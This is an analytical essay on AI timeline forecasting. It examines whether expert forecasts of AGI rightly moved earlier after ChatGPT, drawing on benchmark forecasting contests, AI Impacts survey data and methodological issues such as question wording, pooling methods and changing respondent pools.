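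Much of this happened more or less on schedule, but there were also clear misses, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* lists some of them. The story had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI becoming good at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of AI propaganda that takes up much of the story mostly did not appear. In Collier's (2026) interview *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo said his method was to ask what the obvious next step was for existing technology, and that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

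His forecasts moved only a little after ChatGPT. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which he now runs, gives his medians as about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 in November 2020, 2029 in August 2021 and 2027 in December 2022. He has since moved his median later and then earlier again. The organisation inferred the first two medians from probabilities he had given for 2040, and the November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", not AGI. Even so, his date moved about 20 years earlier during 2020 and only two years earlier around the release of ChatGPT. He had joined OpenAI in the meantime, but said that most of the later change came from public information.

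This is the pattern we would expect if the earlier trend drove the forecasts. But 2020 was the year of GPT-3 as well as the scaling laws, and GPT-3 was a vivid result for the few people who used it. Kokotajlo may have reacted to it as others reacted to ChatGPT two and a half years later.

He also predicted that others would move to earlier dates. In his story, by 2023 almost half of the people who work on AI risk expect a point of no return by 2030, partly because of new arguments and partly because of "the uncanny experience of conversing with their chatbot versions". If he was right that they would be persuaded by a chatbot that was already predictable in 2021, they should have changed their minds then.

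### A jump in capability or in attention?

GPT-3.5, the model family behind ChatGPT, scored 70% on MMLU. That was barely better than the 67.5% scored by Chinchilla, which Google's DeepMind had described eight months before ChatGPT came out but hadn't released to the public. The next large step was GPT-4, which scored 86.4% in March 2023. If we date each score by when the developers presented the model, a straight line from GPT-3's 44% through Chinchilla's score would have reached about 80% by then. So on this measure, only GPT-4 was above the earlier trend, and only somewhat.

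A test like MMLU misses some of what was new in ChatGPT because it doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions or keeps track of a conversation, the skills OpenAI had worked on. But OpenAI had already published that work with InstructGPT, and in December 2022 public awareness of it grew far more than the technology improved.

Epoch AI also combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this feature have improved by 6 points a year. So the speed-up Epoch reports began almost two years after ChatGPT. Epoch's summary gives no scores for the models of late 2022, so there may have been a small jump then too.

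Attention can matter for timelines even if forecasters learn nothing about the technology from it, because it brings in money. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, compared with about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Someone who had predicted every test score might still have underestimated how much investors would spend after trying ChatGPT, and would then have had a good reason to move to an earlier date. That spending did not produce GPT-4, which OpenAI had finished training before it released ChatGPT.

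### Trends that nobody had drawn yet

People who argue today that the trend was obvious are often thinking of a different graph, from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. METR found that time horizons had been doubling about every seven months, a result that Astral Codex Ten's *AI Futures Blogging and AMA* discusses.

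METR published its graph of the length of tasks AI models can complete in 2025, so nobody could have relied on it in mid-2022. Nobody had yet timed people on the right set of tasks to draw a similar one, either. The graph goes back to GPT-2 in 2019, and its trend continues steadily through ChatGPT's release, which looks like strong evidence that nothing unusual happened in late 2022.

Even after the trend was published, forecasters disagreed about how to extend it. Progress had sped up from 2024, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. He often set his forecasts about halfway between the slower and faster trends, and they were too cautious. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that new models had continued the faster trend. Kokotajlo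 lowered his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his from 5.5 to 4.5.

A model that can do one-hour tasks needs a bit more than seven doublings to do tasks that take a person a month of working hours, which would take over four years at the original rate and about two and a half at Kokotajlo's. Forecasters in 2025 had a clean graph with six years of data and still didn't know which trend line to follow. In 2022 they had conflicting estimates of compute growth and a handful of test results, so we should be suspicious of any claim that the right date was obvious.

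### Picking the winners afterwards

Legg, Kurzweil and Kokotajlo are famous because their dates now look good. Hundreds of people have published dates for human-level AI, and some of them were bound to name the late 2020s by luck. In 2009, Legg forecast a date 16 to 19 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found most popular. Someone who said "about 20 years" out of habit would have given about the same date.

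Accounts of AI forecasting tend to leave out people whose dates were too early. Kokotajlo told Collier that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and a few others at Anthropic and OpenAI had been too optimistic about AGI arriving by now. He added that far more people had dismissed AGI as science fiction for years. That is a fair complaint about the sceptics, but it doesn't show that the successful optimists had a good method.

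We can avoid some of this by looking at the reasoning instead of the final date. Legg's reasoning held up less well than his reputation suggests. Al Fin reported that Legg expected computers capable of a billion billion operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to reach that speed on the standard test did so in 2022. In 2011 Legg also expected an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years that would combine basic vision, hearing, movement and language. No system had all of these by the end of 2019. Legg kept his final date even though both of these intermediate steps were late.

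Kokotajlo does better because his story contains dozens of claims about particular years, many of which were right. Finnveden does better still because he used a method that anyone could have copied, and it worked on models that didn't exist when he designed it. But he was predicting test scores, so his success is stronger support for the trend view's claim that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were foreseeable than for its claim that AGI was near.

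A supporter of the trend view could also argue that the early forecasters are evidence for it even if they turn out to be wrong, because they reached early dates from public information and hardly changed them after ChatGPT. But people with early dates have fewer years to cut, so a small change in years can be a large one in proportion. When Kokotajlo, a well-informed optimist, went from 2029 to 2027 in December 2022, he cut the remaining time by about 30%. That is almost as large a proportion as for the average researcher, since the 13-year move in the AI Impacts median for HLMI cut the remaining time by about 35%.

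Lifland's forecasts are harder to explain by the earlier trend. He was following AI test results closely in July 2022, when he wrote that he and other forecasters had "badly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU". He moved his median for AGI from 2060 to about 2050. By January 2024 it was 2038. He told readers of the AI Futures Project that he no longer remembers exactly why, but that it was probably because progress, such as GPT-4, was faster than he had expected. He was very well placed to notice if the public record in mid-2022 had clearly pointed to AGI in the 2030s.

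Lifland may have had the evidence and discounted it. He says that in 2021 he generally assumed that people who work on AI and AI safety are biased towards early dates, or chose their field because they already believed in them. He was already applying the selection objection, which probably made him slower to accept early dates.

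## The case that forecasters learned something real

On the learning view, well-informed people had good reasons in mid-2022 to forecast fairly late dates for AGI, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 then removed some of those reasons. Scaling laws predicted how well a larger model would guess the next word, but not at what point better guessing would let it answer questions, follow instructions or write a decent essay. Most researchers thought those abilities were years away. If they were wrong about that, it made sense to change their AGI dates once they found out.

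### How one result can move a median by ten years

In the earlier example, Ana treated ChatGPT as direct evidence about the date of AGI. Many people instead start with a view about what AGI would require and derive their date from it.

Suppose another forecaster, Ben, thinks in early 2022 that there is a 30% chance that scaling up current methods is enough and a 70% chance that it is not. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that he spreads his probability evenly from 2025 to 2055 in the first case (median 2040) and from 2035 to 2115 in the second (median 2075).

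By 2055 the first case has contributed all of its 30 percentage points. The second is 20 years into its 80-year span and has contributed 17.5 points, for a total of 47.5%. Reaching 50% takes about three more years, so Ben's overall median is 2058.

Then a chatbot appears that Ben thinks was three times as likely if scaling is enough as if it isn't. His odds that scaling is enough go from 30:70 to 90:70, or about 56%. He now sees a 50% chance of AGI by 2048, with 43 points from the possibility that scaling is enough and 7 from the possibility that it isn't. His median is now ten years earlier, although he still expects AGI around 2040 if scaling is enough and around 2075 if it isn't. For a 13-year move like the one in the AI Impacts median for HLMI, the chatbot would have to be about five times as likely if scaling is enough.

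The size of the move also depends on how spread out the dates are within each case. If Ben had been sure of each date to within five years, the same chatbot would have moved his median 29 years, from 2073 to 2044, instead of ten, even though his reaction to the evidence was exactly the same. So a big change in someone's median date doesn't by itself show that they overreacted.

As with Ana, the answer depends on the likelihood ratio. To defend "three times as likely", a supporter of the learning view needs to show that the experts who doubted scaling had also expected language models to perform worse than they did.

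### A contest on test scores

The best records of what people expected come from a contest run by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, who commissioned forecasts of AI test scores on the platform Hypermind in 2021. Steinhardt (2022) told a workshop, in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, that progress on the MATH test had been much faster than predicted. In July 2022, after the first results were in, he published his own predictions for the following year in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*.

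| Test and deadline | Forecaster | Forecast | Best score by the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 13% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind, 2021 | 57% | 67.5% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Metaculus, July 2022 | 74% | 69.6% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 73% | 69.6% |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind, July 2022 | 72.5% | 86.4% |
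| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt, July 2022 | 82% | 86.4% |

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the 2020 report comparing AI models with the brain, discussed the contest in Planned Obsolescence's *Language models surprised us* (2023). The forecasters had thought it extremely unlikely that a model would score above 20% on MATH by June 2022. Steinhardt had expected even less progress, and was surprised by how optimistic their prediction of 52% for 2025 was. A model reached 50% three years early.

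The forecasters' error was understandable. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset," which introduced the benchmark, had reported that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size and that substantial progress would need better algorithms. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a low score.

Google's Minerva broke the trend. Google had trained it further on mathematical writing and prompted it to work through problems in steps. The researchers also had it solve each problem many times and took the most common answer, which added almost 17 percentage points to its score. Making the model almost nine times bigger added only 7. So the forecasters' main mistake was underestimating how much some fairly simple techniques could improve a model, rather than failing to extend a scaling curve. People could only learn this kind of thing by seeing it done.

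Still, the miss on MATH looks worse than it was. Google published the Minerva paper on 29 June 2022, one day before the contest's deadline. The best published score until then was about 7%, so if the deadline had been two days earlier, the forecast of 13% would have been too high. The miss on MMLU is smaller but more convincing, because scores on that test had been rising more steadily.

Forecasters did better after this surprise. In 2021 the Hypermind forecasters expected a score of 21% on MATH by June 2023. A year later they expected 64%, which was close to the actual result. Steinhardt spent an hour with his research group listing ways the scores might improve, then raised his forecast a little because he had been too pessimistic before. He gave about a one in three chance of an MMLU score at least as high as the one GPT-4 eventually got.

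But the Hypermind forecast for MMLU was again much too low, as Steinhardt thought at the time. He had calculated that a model as good as Minerva on the science questions and as good as Chinchilla on the rest would score 74.2%, which was already more than Hypermind's forecast for a year later. One large surprise evidently didn't stop these forecasters from underestimating progress again. Forecasts of 2025 test scores were mostly close, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

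The timing is a problem for the learning view. Steinhardt made his improved forecasts four months before ChatGPT came out, so people who followed these tests closely had already learned that language models were improving faster than expected, and GPT-4's score did not greatly surprise them. If they had good reason to change their AGI dates again in 2023, it must have been something that MATH and MMLU don't measure.

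### Milestones that arrived early

Less formal tasks provide better evidence. In 2016 and again in mid-2022, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a history essay that would get a high grade at school. In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the writer and psychiatrist Scott Alexander compared both sets of answers with what happened.

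In 2022, researchers predicted dates for several milestones that turned out to be too late. Three judges decided that ChatGPT had reached five of the milestones, including answering open-ended factual questions better than an expert. Researchers had expected these five to take between four and ten years, and they took about four months. Cotra also counts writing a history essay, which the researchers had expected in 2025 and GPT-4 could do in 2023. Alexander found nine milestones that AI had reached by mid-2023. The researchers' median date was too late for all nine, and they had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early.

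Researchers made specific predictions a few months before ChatGPT, and ChatGPT proved them wrong, which seems to support the learning view. However, AI had already reached three of the nine milestones when the researchers answered. A program had beaten leading professionals at poker in 2019, but the median answer for that milestone was 2027. Someone who puts a past event five years in the future doesn't know the published record, so their surprise at ChatGPT isn't evidence of whether the record pointed to it.

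Alexander considers whether respondents took these for trick questions and assumed they had misunderstood. But they did just as badly on the five milestones that ChatGPT reached, which were still in the future when they answered. They also ranked the tasks poorly. The correlation between the order they expected and the order in which AI managed the tasks was only 0.1 to 0.2.

The 2016 answers had seemed much better. Alexander counted six milestones that the researchers had expected too early and six that they had expected too late. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened by February 2023, and estimated that the researchers had expected about 9. Progress was faster than they expected in writing and programming and slower in games and robotics. Some of these judgements are debatable. For example,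 Levermore didn't count the history essay, partly because a high-school teacher had judged two of ChatGPT's attempts below average.

Levermore also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have scored 0.26 if they had expected everything to take one and a half times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected everything to come one and a half times as fast.

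These results suggest the researchers were about right on the overall pace, but not that they knew much about individual tasks. Someone who expected 9 of the 32 milestones to be met and gave each the same 28% chance would have scored about 0.22, almost as well as the researchers did. Levermore's method rounded many of their probabilities down, which probably made their score a little worse.

Alexander suspects that researchers were mostly reacting to how hard a task sounds. In both surveys they put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about fifty. This worked well enough in 2016, but it produced terrible forecasts in 2022, when many of the medium tasks were months away or already done. If he is right, most of these researchers didn't have a considered theory of language models that ChatGPT could refute. They still learned something true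 from ChatGPT, but they could have learned part of it in mid-2022 by looking up what AI could already do.

If researchers learned from ChatGPT that AI was further along than they had thought, their dates for these short-term tasks should have moved earlier too. Grace and colleagues asked the 32 questions again in October 2023. The median dates were only 1.0 year earlier on average, and 11 of the 32 were later, even though the HLMI date had moved 13 years earlier.

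That contrast is smaller than it looks, because researchers already expected the tasks much sooner than HLMI. If they expected a task in 2030 when asked in mid-2022, and in 2029 when asked in October 2023, the remaining wait fell from about seven and a half years to a little over five, or by about 30%. That is not far short of the proportional fall for HLMI. The average also mixes writing and programming with folding laundry and running a five-kilometre race, and people should have learned very little about those two physical tasks from a chatbot.

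Some well-known researchers have said that recent AI progress surprised them. Cotra quotes the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who used to think anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away and said that the accelerating progress had caught him "completely" off guard. Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee that he and many others had been "surprised by the giant leap realized by systems like ChatGPT".

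The learning view gets better support from the many researchers who told Cotra that GPT-4's programming and reasoning had surprised them even after they had seen ChatGPT. The novelty of talking to a computer can't easily explain a second surprise a few months later, when they were used to it. This evidence is anecdotal, and Cotra was arguing that experts had been surprised. But it fits the awkward timing of the test scores, because it concerns practical abilities that people found hard to judge from a percentage on MMLU.

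### Expecting to be impressed

An event can justify a large revision to a forecast only if the forecaster didn't expect it. Someone who can predict that seeing a future chatbot will convince them AGI is near should change their forecast now.

A person's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this general rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of accused witches. If an accused woman's fleeing is evidence of guilt, her staying must be evidence of innocence. But accusers took fleeing as proof of guilt, and if the woman stayed, they said the devil had kept her from leaving.

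For Ben, this means that if no good chatbot had appeared, he should have moved his forecast later. Suppose he thought such a chatbot had a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 if scaling is enough and a 20% chance if it isn't. Since he gave a 30% probability to scaling being enough, the chatbot's overall chance was 32%. If it appears, his probability that scaling is enough rises to 56%. If it doesn't, that probability falls to 18% and his median moves to 2066. Weighted by the chance of each outcome, the two new probabilities average to his original 30%. So Ben should move his median ten years earlier after ChatGPT only if he would have moved it about eight years later without it.

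Suppose Clara starts with the same beliefs as Ben, except that she has read the scaling papers and is 90% sure that a good chatbot will appear by the end of 2022. The probability that scaling is enough and the chatbot appears can't be higher than her 30% for "scaling is enough". After seeing the chatbot, the highest probability she can give to scaling is therefore 30 divided by 90, or 33%, which moves her median from 2058 to 2055. If she tries the chatbot and comes away with 2048, she was never really 90% sure, her old date was too late, or her new one is too early.

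In a 2023 essay on predictable updating, Joe Carlsmith, who has worked on AI risk for Open Philanthropy, described being in roughly Clara's position. He was writing about the probability of an AI catastrophe, not timelines, but the same rule applies to both. He had known about scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly. Yet when he tried one of the new models, he felt it was the "real deal", and wrote that "some part of me was still surprised". He compared this to the experience of young men who know war is terrible before they enlist, but only take it in when they reach the trenches.

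Carlsmith concluded that his earlier reasoning had probably been mistaken. In a 2021 report he had put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that the necessary kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures imply a risk of about 8% if such AI exists. He realised that he would be much more worried than that if he actually faced such a system, and he soon more than doubled the 5% estimate.

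He also corrects a common misreading of the rule by noting that people can often predict which way their probability will move, just not the average size of the move. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election will probably become slightly surer after reading the newspaper, but has a 1% chance of changing their mind completely. The rule also implies that nobody should give more than a 50% chance to their probability doubling, or more than a 10% chance to its rising tenfold.

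Carlsmith advises imagining the future model in detail, asking what one would believe after using it, and moving towards that belief now. In 2023, Cotra gave her readers a reason to try this when she predicted that many experts would soon be surprised again, largely because they were underestimating how much companies would spend on training. Both groups in the XPT had expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million, whereas she expected one to pass $1 billion by 2025. Readers who agreed with her, and who thought that seeing the resulting models would make them expect AGI sooner, had no reason to wait for those models before moving their forecasts earlier.

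Carlsmith also thinks that people who find they were wrong should "just say 'oops'" and not cling to an old number for the sake of consistency. On this account, someone who knew the scaling results but changed their forecast only after using a chatbot was right to change it, and the new date may well be better, but they should have changed it earlier.

That description assumes that the later date is the better one, but the rule can only show that two estimates are inconsistent, not which one is wrong. Carlsmith gives the example of a person with a fear of flying, who knows that a crash will seem far more likely once they are on the plane. They shouldn't raise their estimate in advance. He generally trusts his future self more, because his future self will have seen more evidence. A supporter of the vivid-result view would say that an afternoon with a chatbot is more like being on the plane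 than like seeing more evidence.

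## How to compare forecasts made in different years

The three views disagree about why forecasts changed after ChatGPT, but all of them depend on how much the forecasts changed. The simplest way to measure the change is to subtract one median date from another. In the AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers, the median date for HLMI (machines better and cheaper than people at every task) was 2061 in 2016, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and 13 years earlier between the 2022 survey, taken before ChatGPT's release, and the 2023 survey, taken after it.

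A median date can change or stay the same for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinion of AI. Time passes between surveys, survey teams reword questions or combine the answers differently, and different people reply. Those figures may therefore understate how much opinions changed before ChatGPT.

### Time passing without AGI

Suppose that in July 2022 Ana's median forecast for AGI was 2050, and she gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then and she has learned nothing else about AI, she has to drop that 10%, and the remaining 90% becomes her whole forecast. Half of 90 is 45, so her new median is the year in which her old forecast reached 10 + 45 = 55%. A straight line between her old answers for 2045 (40%) and 2055 (60%) puts that at about 2052. Her median is now at least two years later, even though she hasn't changed her mind about AI.

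The general rule follows from the same steps. Write F(y) for the probability that the old forecast gave to AGI arriving by year y. If AGI has not arrived by year t, the forecaster removes F(t) and rescales the rest, so the new probability for year y is

(F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

The new median, m, is the year in which this equals one half. Rearranging gives

F(m) = (1 + F(t)) / 2

The size of this passing-time correction depends on how much probability the old forecast put on the years that have since passed. The forecaster in the first section felt sure of a date between 2048 and 2052, so F(t) is zero until 2048. Until then, F(m) is one half and the median stays where it was.

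A forecaster might give AGI the same 1.5% chance of arriving in every year that it hasn't yet arrived. The forecaster's median arrival date is then always about 46 years away, just as someone trying to roll a six can expect to wait as long after ten failures as before the first roll. That date therefore moves one year later every year.

A median can slip even faster than that. If AGI still hasn't arrived by 2045, Ana has to drop the 40% probability she had put on it arriving by then, and her median becomes the year in which her old forecast reached 70%, or about 2072. Her median has then moved 20 years later in the 15 years since 2030, because she had put a lot of probability on distant dates, which now make up most of what is left. Forecasters may also treat each year of failure as a sign that AGI is hard to build. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* describes a model in which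 every year without AGI lowers the estimated chance of AGI arriving in the next.

For the surveys, the two simple cases give a useful range:

| | 2016 to 2022 | 2022 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Median date for HLMI | 2061 to 2060 | 2060 to 2047 |
| Horizon | 45 to 38 years | 38 to 24 years |
| Old median after drifting, no early probability | 2061 | 2060 |
| Old median after drifting, constant yearly chance | 2067 | 2061 |
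| Movement towards earlier dates | 1 to 7 years | 13 to 14 years |

If the yearly chance was constant, the 2016 forecast put about 9% on the event happening in the six years before the next survey. Once those years had passed without it, the same forecast would have had a median of 2067, the year in which it had originally reached 54%. The researchers' median in the next survey was 2060, only one year earlier than in 2016, but their expectations could have moved earlier by up to seven years.

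Subtracting dates assumes that the old forecast gave AI no chance of arriving before the new forecast was made, while subtracting horizons assumes the same chance of arrival each year. AI Impacts has done both. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) reported a 2022 median of 2059, which the team later revised to 2060, and said that the timeline had become "about eight years shorter" since 2016. Grace and colleagues later described almost the same change as "only one year earlier". Both descriptions are correct, because the first compares horizons and the second compares dates.

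The surveys' 10% dates help to narrow the range. The combined 2016 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2025, about two years later than a constant yearly chance with the same median would imply. A Weibull curve (a smooth curve often used for waiting times) fitted to the survey's 10% and 50% dates puts about 6% on the years before 2022. Once those years pass without HLMI, its median moves to about 2065. Researchers' forecasts therefore probably moved about five years earlier between 2016 and 2022, relative to that date. That is far slower than the shift of 13 or 14 years in the roughly 14 months between the 2022 survey and the next.

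Subtracting one survey's 10% date from another's can be misleading, because the date moves later as years pass without HLMI, even if the forecast curve stays the same. The date was 2025 in the 2016 survey, 2029 in 2022 and 2027 in 2023, which makes researchers look more doubtful about early HLMI after 2016. But on the 2016 curve, six years without HLMI would have moved the date to about 2030, almost exactly what researchers said in 2022. By October 2023 it would have moved to about 2031, so their answer of 2027 was about four years earlier than the 2016 curve implied.

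These calculations treat the combined forecast as if one person held it. But a respondent who was sure in 2016 that HLMI would arrive within five years probably named another early date if they answered again after 2021, so the combined date would have drifted a little less than the formula implies.

Correcting for the year that passed without AGI makes almost no difference when comparing forecasts from 2022 and 2023, because one year is a small part of a 38-year horizon. The correction also pushes dates later, so it can't explain why forecasts moved earlier. It matters much more for people who expect AGI soon, since one year is a fifth of a five-year horizon.

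### The wording of the question

In 2023, respondents who were asked in what year high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would reach a given probability put it 17 years away, while those who were asked how probable it was by a given year put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions of the question at random, so a difference this large must come from the wording.

The gap also appears in the raw answers. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis for AI Impacts, reported a median answer of 20 years when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, but a median of 50% when they were asked for the probability of HLMI within 40 years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) found a similar gap in a 2019 survey and left its cause open.

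Either wording can be used to measure change if it stays the same. Between 2022 and 2023, one horizon fell from 29 years to 17 and the other from 46 to 34, a drop of 12 years under either wording. But comparing the 29 years from 2022 with the 34 from 2023 would suggest that researchers had become more cautious after ChatGPT, and comparing 46 with 17 would make the shift look more than twice as large as it was. This mistake is easy to make with surveys from different teams, which may each have used only one of the wordings.

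The HLMI question in AI Impacts' 2016 survey mistakenly used 10, 20 and 40 years, while the other questions used 10, 20 and 50. AI Impacts kept the 40 in later surveys so that the answers would remain comparable.

The choice of milestone matters even more. In 2023 the median for FAOL, which covers every occupation instead of every task, was 69 years later than the median for HLMI. The gap was also over 60 years in 2016 and 2022. Such a gap makes little sense, because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. But only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Also, people who answered the FAOL question had first considered four particular occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about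 a hard case may have made full automation seem further away.

Reports of the survey mostly leave out the FAOL date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave a date for either milestone, of which six gave only the HLMI date and one gave both. This omission doesn't affect measurements of change, as long as people compare HLMI dates with HLMI dates. But it makes "researchers expect human-level AI in 2047" a much less reliable claim than "researchers moved their HLMI date 13 years earlier".

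Small changes to a definition can also hide a real change of opinion. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked most of their respondents when machines would be able to do over 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid human. The 2016 definition had required machines to do every task, and at lower cost. The median forecast was 2060, close to the 2016 result, and the researchers took this as a sign that expert opinion was stable. But the new milestone should be easier to reach, so a similar date may mean that experts had come to expect slower progress. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare with the 2022 results. Metaculus forecasts are similarly hard to compare when a question's definition has changed.

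Forecasts can sometimes be compared even when a question's wording has changed, if the dates moved in the opposite direction from the one the new wording would cause. For narrower milestones, the 2016 survey asked when each would be feasible for AI, while Zhang and colleagues asked in 2019 when AI would achieve it publicly. Public achievement can't come before feasibility, so an earlier date in 2019 must reflect a real change of mind or a different set of respondents. For example, the median date for AI writing a *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. A later date would have been much less informative, because respondents might only have been allowing time for someone to do what was already feasible.

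Comparisons can also mislead when forecasts answer the same question with different statistics. In Shane Legg's 2011 forecast, for example, the most likely year was three years earlier than the mean, so anyone who compared the two would see a three-year delay even though the forecast hadn't changed.

Newspapers made roughly this mistake with *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. The AI Futures Project says that the Guardian and others compared the year the forecasters had previously considered most likely with the output of a new model. They also mistook the model's default setting, which reflected Lifland's view, for Kokotajlo's. Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by less than three years, from 2028 to the end of 2030.

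### Turning many answers into one date

The AI Impacts medians come from fitting a gamma curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. Choices made in either step could change the median date.

A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't match all three of a person's answers. Adamczewski found that the worst fits matched two answers and missed the third. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through every point, but the combined result hardly changed because most of the original fits had been acceptable.

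The choice between mean and median matters more. Suppose three people give AGI a 90%, 10% and 5% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 100%, 95% and 30% chance by 2100. The mean is 35% for 2040 and 75% for 2100, while the median is 10% and 95%. One high forecast raises the mean for 2040 and one low forecast reduces it for 2100, whereas the median is just the middle forecast. For all six milestones he plotted, Adamczewski found that the median gave lower probabilities than the mean in the early years and higher ones later.

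Other methods handle extreme answers poorly. Averaging the years instead of the probabilities fails because some people answer "never", which the 2023 survey recorded as 100 million years. One such answer among a thousand would add 100,000 years to the mean. Some forecasting researchers prefer to average odds by multiplying them together and taking a root, which gives more weight to very confident forecasts. But this doesn't work when people answer 0% or 100%, as many respondents did.

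Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median, the flexible curves, and the HLMI and FAOL answers together, with equal weight on each milestone:

| 2023 survey | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original analysis, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, HLMI and FAOL combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His reanalysis of the same survey gives a median date 26 years later. When he kept the two milestones separate, his methods gave about the same median years as the original ones, so nearly all of the difference comes from adding the answers about full automation of labor (FAOL). He is only moderately confident that combining the milestones is an improvement, and has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean. He is much more confident that summaries should show how widely experts disagree. The middle half of the experts gave full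 automation by 2048 a chance between 1% and 60%.

The reanalysis is a reasonable summary of what researchers thought in 2023, but it covers only that year. If someone compared its estimate of 2073 with the published estimate of 2060 from 2022, they would conclude that researchers' forecasts had moved 13 years later after ChatGPT, the reverse of the usual result.

A one-year change in a published median is too small to show which way opinion moved, because even a modest change of method can reverse its direction. Zhang and colleagues drew a single curve for the group from the median parameters of individual respondents' gamma curves. Applied to the 2016 survey, this method gives a median of 2058 instead of 2061. The published median from 2022 is 2060, which is one year earlier than 2061 but two years later than 2058.

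Using the same method in both years removes most of this problem, but the method still affects whose changes of mind count. Suppose ten people each give AGI a 40% chance by 2050, and after ChatGPT four of them raise that to 90%. The mean rises to 60%, so the averaged forecast now reaches 50% before 2050. The median of the ten answers is still 40%, because most people haven't changed theirs. A big shift in an averaged forecast could therefore come from a minority changing their minds.

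Grace and colleagues took the raw number of years that people gave for a 50% chance of HLMI, dropped the most extreme answers at both ends, and averaged the rest. The 2023 average was 12.5 years shorter than the 2022 average, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4 years. This comparison uses no fitted curves and no "never" answers, and it gives nearly the same shift as the published medians, so the pooling method did not cause the change after 2022.

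### Who answers

Researchers can survey a new sample of experts each time to learn what the field thinks now, or survey the same people again (a panel) to learn whether individuals changed their minds. The argument about ChatGPT is about the second question.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed both a fresh sample and people who had answered the 2016 survey. They contacted all 352 of the 2016 respondents and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This panel's median forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2062 to 2076. The fresh sample's forecast was 2060, two years later than the 2016 result calculated with the same pooling method. The passage of time would account for only about three years of the panel's 14-year shift.

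The panel may have become more pessimistic while more optimistic newcomers kept the field's average steady. But the panel answered using the old definition and the fresh sample used the easier one, which could also explain some of the difference. The panel also had only 49 people, and its change was not statistically significant. The result is therefore weak evidence about what researchers believed, and a bigger panel would help.

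During a boom, newcomers to the field are a serious problem for surveys that draw a fresh sample each time. Suppose established researchers give AGI by 2045 a 40% chance and recent arrivals give it 60%, perhaps because optimism drew them to the field. If newcomers grow from a fifth of the sample to half of it, the average rises from 44% to 50% and the survey's median date moves to 2045, even though no one has changed their mind.

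The field grew. Zhang and colleagues contacted all 2,652 authors from two leading conferences in 2018. AI Impacts contacted a random half of the authors from the same conferences in 2021, about 4,271 people, so the number of authors had at least tripled in three years. Respondents to AI Impacts' surveys had typically spent only five years in their area of AI.

This makes the comparison between 2016 and 2022 less reliable, but probably not the one between 2022 and 2023. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2022. They had written nearly all of those papers before ChatGPT came out, so it didn't draw them into the field. Grace and colleagues also found no significant link between how long respondents had worked in the field and when they expected HLMI.

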